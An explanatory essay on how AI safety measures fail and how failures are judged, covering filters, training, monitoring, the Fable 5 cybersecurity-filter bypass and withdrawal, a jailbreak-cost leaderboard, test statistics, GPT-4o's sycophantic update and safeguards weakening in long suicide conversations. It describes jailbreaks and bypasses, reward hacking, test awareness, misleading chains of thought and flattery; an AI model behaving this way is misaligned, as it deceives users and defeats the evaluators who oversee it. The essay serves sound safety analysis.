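# AI safety measures that failed, and how their failures are weighed

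## What counts as a safety measure, and as its failure

AI safety measures are steps people take to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. The harm can start with a user who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, for example, or with a system that gives dangerous advice or deletes files nobody asked it to touch. Developers train models to refuse some requests, put filters around the models, confine them, monitor them, have people supervise them, and sometimes withhold them from release. Each of these measures has failed in testing or in real use. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a filter they built at the AI company Anthropic and concede on the first page that "no defenses are perfectly robust".

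To judge the failure of a safety measure, one needs to know what the measure was, where it sat in the system, and in what sense it failed. The terms for describing these come partly from AI research and partly from older branches of engineering, and the two sets of terms do not quite match.

### Where the measures sit

A chatbot starts out as a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers (its weights) rather than on rules a programmer wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, divides development into stages. Developers first collect and clean text, images and other material from across the internet. In pre-training, the network then processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when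 the network makes mistakes. The result is a base model. Developers can already take one safety measure at this stage by leaving dangerous material, such as some virology papers, out of the data. Such filtering seems to work better for whole fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and sorting that much text without errors is hard and expensive.

A base model knows a lot but behaves erratically and follows instructions poorly. Developers correct this in post-training, and the standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Dung and Mai (2025) explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that human raters first judge the model's outputs. Developers use those judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs as the raters would. They then adjust the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the raters consistently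 reward harmless behaviour, the model drifts towards it. This requires raters to recognise good answers and the reward model to reproduce their preferences. Raters also like agreement, so models trained this way sometimes flatter the user.

Flattery is a mild case of a more general problem. Training improves a model's score, but the score is only a proxy for what the designers want. Reward hacking means earning a high score, in training or testing, in a way the designers did not intend. For example, if developers reward a model whenever its code passes a set of automatic checks, code that only produces the expected outputs for those checks earns the same reward as a real solution.

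Post-training also includes training against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Developers write jailbreaks themselves and train the model to refuse them, but they need a specific example of an attack before they can train against it. Attackers keep finding new attacks, so this training tends to lag behind.

The measures described so far change the model itself, but several others are separate parts of the product that people use. A filter is a separate model, a classifier, that reads requests or answers and blocks or reroutes the dangerous ones. A miss is a dangerous case that the filter lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless case that it blocks or flags. Cunningham and colleagues split their filter into two stages to reduce computation. The first stage uses little compute and checks every exchange between user and chatbot. A slower,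 more accurate second stage checks only the exchanges that the first one flags. Because the first stage doesn't refuse anything, it can raise many false alarms without blocking harmless exchanges.

An AI agent is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser or a computer's file system, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little help. Its mistakes can therefore be actions as well as wrong answers. One remedy is the sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the agent from reaching other systems. For example, a sandbox might block the agent from posting to the internet. But a lot of useful work requires reaching other systems, and a strict sandbox is unsuitable for that work.

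Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Monitors, whether software or people, can read it for signs of a harmful plan, in addition to watching what users ask and what the agent does. The chain of thought is useful evidence but an unreliable record of what drives the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a model trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to write misleading reasoning.

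People can also approve or override a system's decisions. This is essential in some safety-critical uses but impractical in others, such as a chatbot with millions of users, where nobody can approve each reply. Human supervisors also tend to trust the machine more than they should, which psychologists call automation bias.

Deciding whether to release a model is also a safety measure. Many large developers have published frameworks that tie certain dangerous capabilities to certain precautions. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the "High" level requires security controls and safeguards, and if a model reaches the "Critical" level, further development must halt until the controls meet a stricter standard. In 2025 several developers released new models with heightened safeguards because they could not rule out that the models had crossed such a threshold. The decision matters even more for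 a model whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can recall the files afterwards.

### Failure, failure mode and root cause

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as any condition under which a safety technique has a "non-negligible chance" of failing to protect. They wrote this with training methods in mind, but it also applies to filters, sandboxes and supervisors. A failure mode can exist for years without causing harm, because the condition may never arise or another measure may catch what the first one missed. Evaluators must decide for themselves how large a chance counts as non-negligible.

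The definition also covers conditions unrelated to a measure's technical quality. Dung and Mai list as one failure mode that developers may be unwilling or unable to accept the safety tax, meaning the money, speed, capability or usefulness they give up by using a measure. A method that would work perfectly protects nobody if no developer adopts it. Dung and Mai also do not accept that a mathematical proof of safety rules out failure modes, because the proof may rest on too narrow a definition of safety, or the proven system may perform so poorly that people use something else.

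A household example helps to distinguish the terms. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (Ahrens, 2019), a study for the US National Fire Protection Association, describes a fire in a one-storey house in Michigan. A space heater ignited clothes left to dry overnight. The only smoke alarm, in the hallway, had no battery. Two residents died and three were injured.

The failure is the event, which here is that the alarm did not sound that night when it should have. The failure mode is the condition that stopped it from sounding, a missing battery. A missing or disconnected battery was the reason in 43% of US home fires from 2012 to 2016 in which an alarm should have operated but did not. The root cause is whatever explains why the battery was missing. Ahrens gives no reason for the Michigan house, but observes that people often disable smoke alarms because of unwanted activations, typically from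 cooking, or because a low battery chirps in the middle of the night.

The choice of repair depends on whether one is addressing the failure mode or its causes. If someone has taken the battery out of a smoke alarm, a new battery removes the failure mode for the time being. But if the alarm hangs next to the stove, somebody will probably take the new battery out too, and the lasting repair is to move the alarm. This is why NASA, which requires a root-cause analysis after an accident, has its investigators identify the direct cause and the root causes separately and then look for ways to prevent a recurrence.

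Electropedia's *failure* (2015), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines the word as "loss of ability to perform as required". This engineering definition suits a valve that has stopped working better than a filter that never recognised a certain kind of request, because the filter has lost no ability when such a request arrives. For AI measures, it seems more sensible to count as a failure any occasion on which the measure should have provided protection but did not.

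Electropedia defines a failure mode as the "manner in which failure occurs" and gives "does not open" as the example for a valve. An engineer would therefore say that the Michigan alarm's failure mode was "does not sound" and list the empty battery slot among the causes. Dung and Mai's usage has an advantage for AI, where the manner of failure is often the same (the harmful answer came out) and the conditions under which it happens are more interesting. People can look for those conditions before anything has gone wrong.

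### Failing open and failing closed

Designers can choose in advance what a system does when a safety measure breaks down. Suppose the server running a chatbot's filter crashes. The measure fails open if the chatbot keeps answering without the filter, which lets anything dangerous through. It fails closed if the chatbot stops answering until the filter is back, which blocks harmless requests too.

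Failing open is tempting because it keeps a product working and so saves on administration and support, according to MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses. Besides the danger itself, it gives the people in charge a false sense of security. For example, a smoke alarm without a battery fails open silently, so a house with a dead alarm sounds the same as a house without a fire. The low-battery chirp is meant to alert people to the problem, but it is also one of the reasons they disable alarms.

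Failing closed can be unsafe. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *fail safe* means shutting down in a way that prevents damage to property and life but might still allow a security breach. *Fail secure* means shutting down in a way that keeps the system secure but might still cause damage. An electronic door that unlocks in a power cut lets people escape but also lets thieves in, while one that locks keeps thieves out but traps the people inside. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records poses a similar problem. Its fallback, the supposedly safe action for when something goes wrong, is to stop or ask a human, and whether that is safe depends on what the agent was doing at the time.

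A filter fails open when it goes down and traffic continues unfiltered. This differs from a miss, in which a filter that is running normally misjudges a request. Operators can detect a crash and prepare a fallback for it. They get no such signal from a miss or from a failure of safety training, in which the model answers the question and nothing marks the answer as a failure.

### Failing in a test and failing in use

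Developers find many failures before release by red-teaming, which means having people deliberately try to defeat a measure. Failures found this way harm nobody, and testers can repeat them, vary the conditions one at a time and count the results. Cunningham and colleagues reported that red-teamers found 13 high-risk weaknesses in an older filter over about 695,000 queries, and 2 in a newer design over about 226,000. The newer design's rate was roughly half the older one's, though two weaknesses are too few to estimate a rate reliably.

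Such counts do not measure how often the same conditions will arise among ordinary users, and they cover only what the testers thought to try. A universal jailbreak is one that works across a whole class of requests. When the same team tested a cheaper version of the newer design, its paid red-teamers found no universal jailbreak that drew out answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Tests of the model itself are also complicated by test awareness, which means that a model may detect that it is probably being tested and behave differently as a result. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, test awareness had become more common over the year before the report's publication, and models had also found loopholes in evaluations more often.

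Real use provides some evidence that tests lack. False alarms, for instance, are best counted on real traffic. Anthropic's team ran the final version of its filter in the background on live traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the false alarm rate was at most 0.05%. Unlike a test of a single part, a harmful failure in use also shows that the conditions for that failure occur outside the laboratory and that none of the other measures in place prevented the harm.

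Misses are hard to count in real use. A dangerous answer that nobody notices leaves no record, and developers differ widely in how much they disclose about the failures they do notice. Fire statistics have the same gap. The figures on alarms that did not sound come only from reported fires, and Ahrens cites a 2004–2005 survey in which households had dealt with 97% of home fires without a fire department's help. Those unreported fires were probably smaller, and the alarms may have performed differently in them.

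### Types of failure

Failures of AI safety measures fall into a handful of types, according to what went wrong.

| Type of failure | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| The claim was stricter or looser than people assumed | People judged the measure against a promise that its developers had not made |
| The test did not resemble use | The measure worked under test conditions, and real conditions differed in a way that mattered |
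| Training hid the fault | Training removed the visible signs of a fault and left the fault in the model |
| The measure was absent, incomplete or its alarm ignored | The protection was missing or only partly in place, or nobody acted on its warning |
| The measure itself did harm | The measure operated, and its operation caused damage |
| Several measures failed together | One condition defeated measures that should have backed each other up |

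One event can belong in more than one row. A smoke alarm with no battery is an absent measure, but if the householder removed the battery because cooking kept setting off the alarm, those false alarms are part of the explanation. The last row is the hardest to fill in from single incidents because it concerns how measures relate to each other. Dung and Mai compared seven training and design techniques and tentatively concluded that many of their failure modes overlap.

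## Deciding whether a measure has failed

People who argue about whether a safety measure failed often have not agreed on what it was meant to do. It helps to first write down what the measure was supposed to prevent, for whom, and at what rate, and then to ask what observation would show that it did not do so.

Suppose a developer says that its filter blocks 99% of requests for malicious software. One request that gets through doesn't refute this, because the developer has already allowed for one in a hundred. A tester would need to make several hundred attempts and get clearly more than 1% of them through. A single miss would refute a claim that the filter blocks every such request. A developer who only calls the filter "robust" hasn't made a definite claim, and people will assume a number of their own. Whether the filter has failed also depends on whom it was supposed to stop, since a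 filter that stops a curious teenager may not stop a professional who can spend a month on it.

People disagreed in this way about Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 and switched off three days later because of a US government order.

### What Anthropic had claimed

Anthropic released the same model as two products, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 had no cybersecurity filters, and because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Everyone else got Fable 5, which had filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. When a filter flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. In its launch announcement, Anthropic estimated that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

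The filters clearly had to hold against anyone in the general public, including criminals, but the rest of the claim is harder to pin down. The announcement opened by calling Fable 5 a model "that we've made safe for general use", which on its own suggests a much stricter promise than the one Anthropic made much further down. There, Anthropic wrote that it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and that it aimed to make any that remained slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

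The test results in the announcement fit the weaker claim. The filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, but nobody tried to evade them in those tests. An outside partner sent single harmful requests, some using one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. A bug bounty, in which outsiders look for flaws, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had made progress towards one in a brief first round.

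None of this shows how often a determined attacker would succeed. The most definite claim it supports is that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak and that finding one would take a lot of work. Finding one with little work would refute that claim.

### The bypass and the withdrawal

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way to get requests past the cybersecurity filter, and Fable 5 then identified vulnerabilities in software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and later that day he described it to the Treasury Secretary.

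The accounts of 12 June differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the government spent hours in talks that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic describes a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down and received no details of the threat.

The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all customers by about 10 p.m.

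On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it worked with the government to train a new filter to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and that the filter blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic adds that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

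Users lost access to Fable 5 for 18 full days. After its return, the new filter flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July and needed paid credits after that, but this doesn't seem to result from the repair, because the launch plan had already scheduled a switch to credits on 23 June for lack of computing capacity. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update to a different filter that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

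### Two weighings of the same bypass

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. The demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. The company did not think this justified recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

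By the end of June, Anthropic had more detailed comparisons, in which Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration.

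Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a large stake in the results, but it has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the export controls. The signers named several rival models that could do the same kind of work.

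Officials believed that the exposure was serious and that Anthropic would not deal with it. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model. Amodei refused, according to Sacks's post as reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

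An official also told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats, because none had reached the level of Mythos. This helps explain the officials' reasoning, since they were judging the model behind the filter while Anthropic was judging the answers that had come through it.

Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* contains a good argument for the officials' side. Anthropic itself had decided that the model without safeguards was too dangerous for the public, and if people can easily get around the safeguards, the public more or less has that model. The argument depends on how much of the model the bypass unlocked, and the published evidence points to a small part. As Kahn notes, Amazon's method did not unlock the ability that made Mythos notable, finding several vulnerabilities and chaining them into an attack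 without human help.

Nolan also relays a more alarming report from the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company. Even if the suspicion was correct, it would show only that an adversary tried the method, not that the adversary gained anything from it.

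It is hard to tell from outside whether Anthropic "refused to fix" the bypass. Anthropic had 90 minutes and spent them arguing, so it did decline to withdraw its model, but it could hardly have trained a new filter in that time. Later events are better evidence. Moussouris had written that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders, while Sacks had written that the issue, "while serious, should be easily resolved". Anthropic blocked the technique almost completely in under three weeks, so Moussouris was too pessimistic about a repair. But the repair made Fable 5 less useful for ordinary coding, which is roughly what she had predicted.

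### Three standards

The two sides were applying different standards, and the verdict on Fable 5 depends on which one is used.

| Standard | What would refute it | Fable 5 in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No bypass at all | Any dangerous request that gets past the safeguards | Refuted, on a broad reading of "dangerous" |
| No universal jailbreak | One method that works across a whole class of dangerous requests | Not refuted by 30 June |
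| No added danger beyond what is already available | A bypass that gives attackers something they can't get from other tools | Not refuted by the published evidence |

Only the strictest standard clearly favours the officials, and no model meets it. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that his team had broken every system it tested. Anthropic had not promised to meet this standard, and warned in its statement of 12 June that applying it across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Because every model fails the standard, it can support a case against releasing any of them, but not for withdrawing only one.

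It is unclear whether officials demanded a guarantee against any jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan write that officials were insisting on guardrails "that can't be bypassed", but attribute this to unspecified "press accounts". Many experts replied that all current models are open to some form of jailbreak and that nobody knows a technical fix. The officials' public position was narrower. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic had patched this particular jailbreak. The outcome also fits that narrower demand, since the government lifted the controls after Anthropic had blocked one technique in over 99% of cases, even though Anthropic repeated on the same day that full robustness was probably impossible. Somebody in the government may have asked for a guarantee during the talks, but if so, the government settled for much less.

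Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak by 30 June, which favours Anthropic. Amazon's method gave access to only one kind of behaviour. But counting only universal jailbreaks as failures can excuse too much, because a narrow bypass could still be disastrous if its one output is, say, an unknown flaw in software that runs on millions of machines. Anthropic accepts this point in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it published after the models returned. Assessors using the scale can raise the rating of a narrow or unreliable technique when a single output is severe enough.

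Comparing what a bypass produces with what is already available comes closest to measuring whether anyone is in more danger than before. Here too the evidence favours Anthropic, but it is incomplete. Amazon's researchers used code with known vulnerabilities, which weaker models could also find, so the outputs in the report were nothing special. It remains unclear what the same method would have produced on harder code, where a stronger model might have outperformed its rivals. Anthropic doesn't mention such a trial in its account of its tests.

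The baseline for this comparison also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. On the draft scale, which runs from 0 to 4, assessors score the attacker's gain in capability, the breadth of that gain, the ease of turning it into an attack, and the ease of obtaining the technique. If the gain in capability is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational. Anthropic, whose product was in dispute, has therefore made the standard most favourable to it the first step, although it is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners and has asked for criticism.

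The filter can also be judged without comparisons, by whether it blocked what its makers wanted it to block. Anthropic has since published a list in four categories. The filter should block prohibited uses such as ransomware, and also "high-risk dual use", which includes writing exploits and finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't. It blocks a large share of "low-risk dual use" as a safety margin, and should leave benign work alone. Most of what Amazon obtained seems to belong in the low-risk category. The one exploit demonstration looks like a real miss, even if it was of little use to an attacker, since any of eight other models would have supplied it. The list describes the filter after the repair, and Anthropic knew about Amazon's report when it wrote the list, so it is imperfect evidence of what the filter was meant to block in June. Still, it seems fair to say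 that the filter failed on a small scale and that this did not refute Anthropic's main claim about it.

### The cost of defeating a safeguard

Anthropic's stated aim at launch was to make jailbreaks slow and costly. Evaluators can measure that directly by how much time or money an attacker needs to defeat a safeguard. Every system may be breakable, but some take far more work than others. Davies reported that the time his team needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

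In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, measured the cost in dollars. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested four leading models on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: biology, chemistry, explosives, radiological and nuclear threats, and cyberattacks. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from mostly public techniques, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they first screened the attacks on small samples. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

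| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's own summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and is a lower bound. Zero successes in 1,000 random attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about one in 260, on the type of 95% interval that Timm and colleagues use for their counts. Even so, $14,000 is about 240 times $58, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

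In the summary, FAR.AI also overstates one result, writing that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". In the full report, $58 is the cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain. Most of the attacks from random search worked in only one domain, and none of the expert-built attacks was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

An automated grader decided whether each attack had succeeded. When Timm and colleagues compared its grades with human judgments on 600 examples, they found that the grader wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the errors were evenly spread, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% cut-off, and would not be counted. The true number of universal jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than the table shows. Timm and colleagues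 found similar error rates for the models they could compare and don't think the errors affect the ranking.

The dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The tests also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can be more powerful, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate. The Fable 5 tests took place in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had replaced the cybersecurity filter, so they can't show how the June version would have performed.

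FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with the results. To meet it, a developer must have reasonable, up-to-date defences that prevent any known or easily found version of the listed attacks from reliably producing operational help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Other developers already use defences that would be enough. A model that falls short therefore has a weakness its developer could have prevented, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

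A cost figure also needs a description of what the attacker gets for the money. Amazon's bypass must have been cheap to find, since Jassy was discussing it with officials two days after the release, but it gave an attacker very little. FAR.AI's counts would exclude it, because they include only attacks that succeed on most of a domain's harmful requests.

The comparison also shows a problem with judging a bypass by whether the answers it produces are already available. An attacker refused by one model can try another, and if a capable model costs $58 to break, a great many dangerous answers count as already available. Each developer could then truthfully say that its own leak added nothing, and developers would be held only to the standard of the least protected model on the market.

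## What a passed test shows, and what it misses

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in 1,000 random attempts. A result like this is more reassuring when there are more trials and when those trials resemble what people do with the system. The limit set by the number of trials is easy to calculate, but whether the trials resemble real use is much harder to establish.

### Three divided by n

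Suppose a safety measure fails with probability *p* on each use, and the uses are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can ask how large *p* could be before that result became surprising. The usual cut-off is a 5% chance, so the tester solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the largest such *p* is roughly 3/*n*.

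For 1,000 clean trials the bound is 0.3%, or one failure in 333 uses. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of 1,000 would happen less than 5% of the time. (FAR.AI's 1,000 attacks allowed a slightly higher rate, about one in 260, because a two-sided interval keeps only half of the 5% for the upper end.)

If people use the system ten million times a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures a day. The true number may well be zero, but a test of this size can't distinguish zero from 30,000.

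| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Daily failures still possible at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

Testing alone is a poor way to show that a failure is very rare. A developer who wanted to be confident of at most one failure a day would need 30 million trials without a failure, the equivalent of three days of real traffic. Whether this limitation matters depends on the kind of failure. 30,000 clumsy answers a day may be tolerable, but 30,000 usable weapon recipes would not be.

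Even these bounds are too low if the trials are not independent. If the 1,000 trials are ten scenarios run 100 times each, and the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario, the tester has evidence from only about ten cases, and the bound is about 26%. The bounds are also too low if the grader misses failures. With a grader that misses 23.6% of them, as FAR.AI's did, 1,000 trials with no recorded failures provide about as much evidence as 764 with a perfect grader, and the bound rises to 0.39% even if the trials are independent.

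The most serious problem arises when real use differs from the test. Suppose one real use in 200 is of a kind the testers never thought of, and the measure fails on 5% of those. At ten million uses a day, that is 2,500 failures. The testers could run a million trials of the kinds they did think of without a failure, calculate an upper bound of 30 failures a day, and be wrong by a factor of more than 80. Another million trials of the same kinds would make them more confident without revealing the error. The mix of uses also changes, because attackers look for whatever works and share it.

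### Multiplying a test rate by all traffic

People also make this mistake in the opposite direction. Someone on an AI safety forum took a 0.4% failure rate, the best result for one training method, and multiplied it by an estimate that leading AI models receive tens of millions of requests a day, which gives more than a hundred thousand failures a day. They then contrasted the 0.4% with a nuclear-safety standard of 0.00001%.

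The 0.4% is how often a specially trained model still acted covertly in scenarios that researchers had written to elicit that behavior. Most requests, such as one for a lasagne recipe, are nothing like those scenarios and give the model no reason to hide anything. The general worry is still reasonable, since a small rate can produce many failures across a huge volume of requests.

A better estimate separates uses that offer this sort of temptation from those that don't. If *s* is the share of uses that do, the expected number of failures is the total number of uses times [*s* × (rate under temptation) + (1 − *s*) × (rate otherwise)]. The forum argument amounts to setting *s* to 1. If only one use in 10,000 were tempting, ten million daily uses would include 1,000 such cases and produce about four failures, plus any among the other uses. Nobody has published a good estimate of *s*, so neither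 four nor a hundred thousand should be read as a forecast.

The error could also make the problem look too small. Real temptations may be stronger than the invented ones, and a model may behave better when it detects that a temptation is invented. The nuclear comparison also lacks a necessary conversion, because engineers usually set nuclear safety targets per hour of operation or per demand on a protective system, not per request.

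A rate measured on real traffic, such as the 0.05% of exchanges that Anthropic's filter flagged, does scale this way if the traffic stays similar.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had reviewed the update in four ways and launched it anyway.

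The fault came from training. OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (the company's published description of good behaviour), and whether users like it. The weights on these signals determine which answers become more likely. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

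Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an invented example, the main signal rates an honest answer two points above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings put the flattering one five points higher. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and the user ratings have 10%, the honest answer scores 1.3 points higher overall. At 70% and 30%, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher, and training starts to push the model towards flattery even though neither signal rates the answers any differently than before.

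OpenAI called this an early assessment and had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. In its first, much shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which is compatible with the longer explanation.

| Review | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
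| Expert testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers said that it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch; none tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test | A small number of users try the new model, and OpenAI compares their ratings and usage | Users seemed to like it |

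The A/B test partly measured how often people pressed thumbs-up, which was also one of the things OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of honesty would be expected to do well on such a test. A bigger sample would not have helped, because it would only have measured more precisely how much people enjoyed the flattery.

The expert testers came closest to catching the problem, but they did not identify it as sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, yet nobody listed it as something to look for in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company had to weigh good results from automated tests and A/B tests against the testers' vague unease, and it went with the results. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we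 missed with sycophancy*, argues that OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting those results overrule the testers.

OpenAI agrees that it made the wrong call, but it is hard to say how bad the decision was at the time. Expert testers' feeling that something is slightly off is strong evidence if they rarely report it, but weak if they report it about every second update and most of those turn out fine. OpenAI hasn't published how often they report it.

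OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, watched the early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days meant a lot of conversations.

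Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. Volunteers would try some models in an "alpha" phase before general release. The sycophancy tests should catch a repeat of this fault. I think the promise about qualitative evidence matters more for faults nobody has a test for yet, though it will be hard to keep when a launch is due and the numbers are good. The volunteers are less likely to help with the most worrying cases, because people who sign up to test software are probably not typical of those who turn to a chatbot in distress.

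### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

In spring 2025, OpenAI was already testing its models' answers about suicide before launching them. On 26 August 2025, in the post *Helping people when they need it most*, it admitted that its safeguards for such conversations worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For instance, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

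A test made of short exchanges would miss this for two reasons. First, the risk accumulates over a conversation. If each reply had a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 1,000 replies would have a 63% chance of containing at least one harmful reply. Second, as OpenAI described, the chance per reply rises as the conversation gets longer, so a tester who samples only opening messages measures the rate where it is lowest. Failures are also most dangerous for people who talk to a chatbot for months about wanting to die.

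On the day of OpenAI's post, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide that April, sued the company in San Francisco. They alleged that over several months ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and given him information about methods. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied responsibility for his death, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

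Those are the two sides' positions in a lawsuit, not court findings, and they contradict each other less than they seem to. A test that scores one reply at a time would count each of those hundred referrals as a pass. The family was concerned with the whole conversation, which could go badly wrong despite the referrals.

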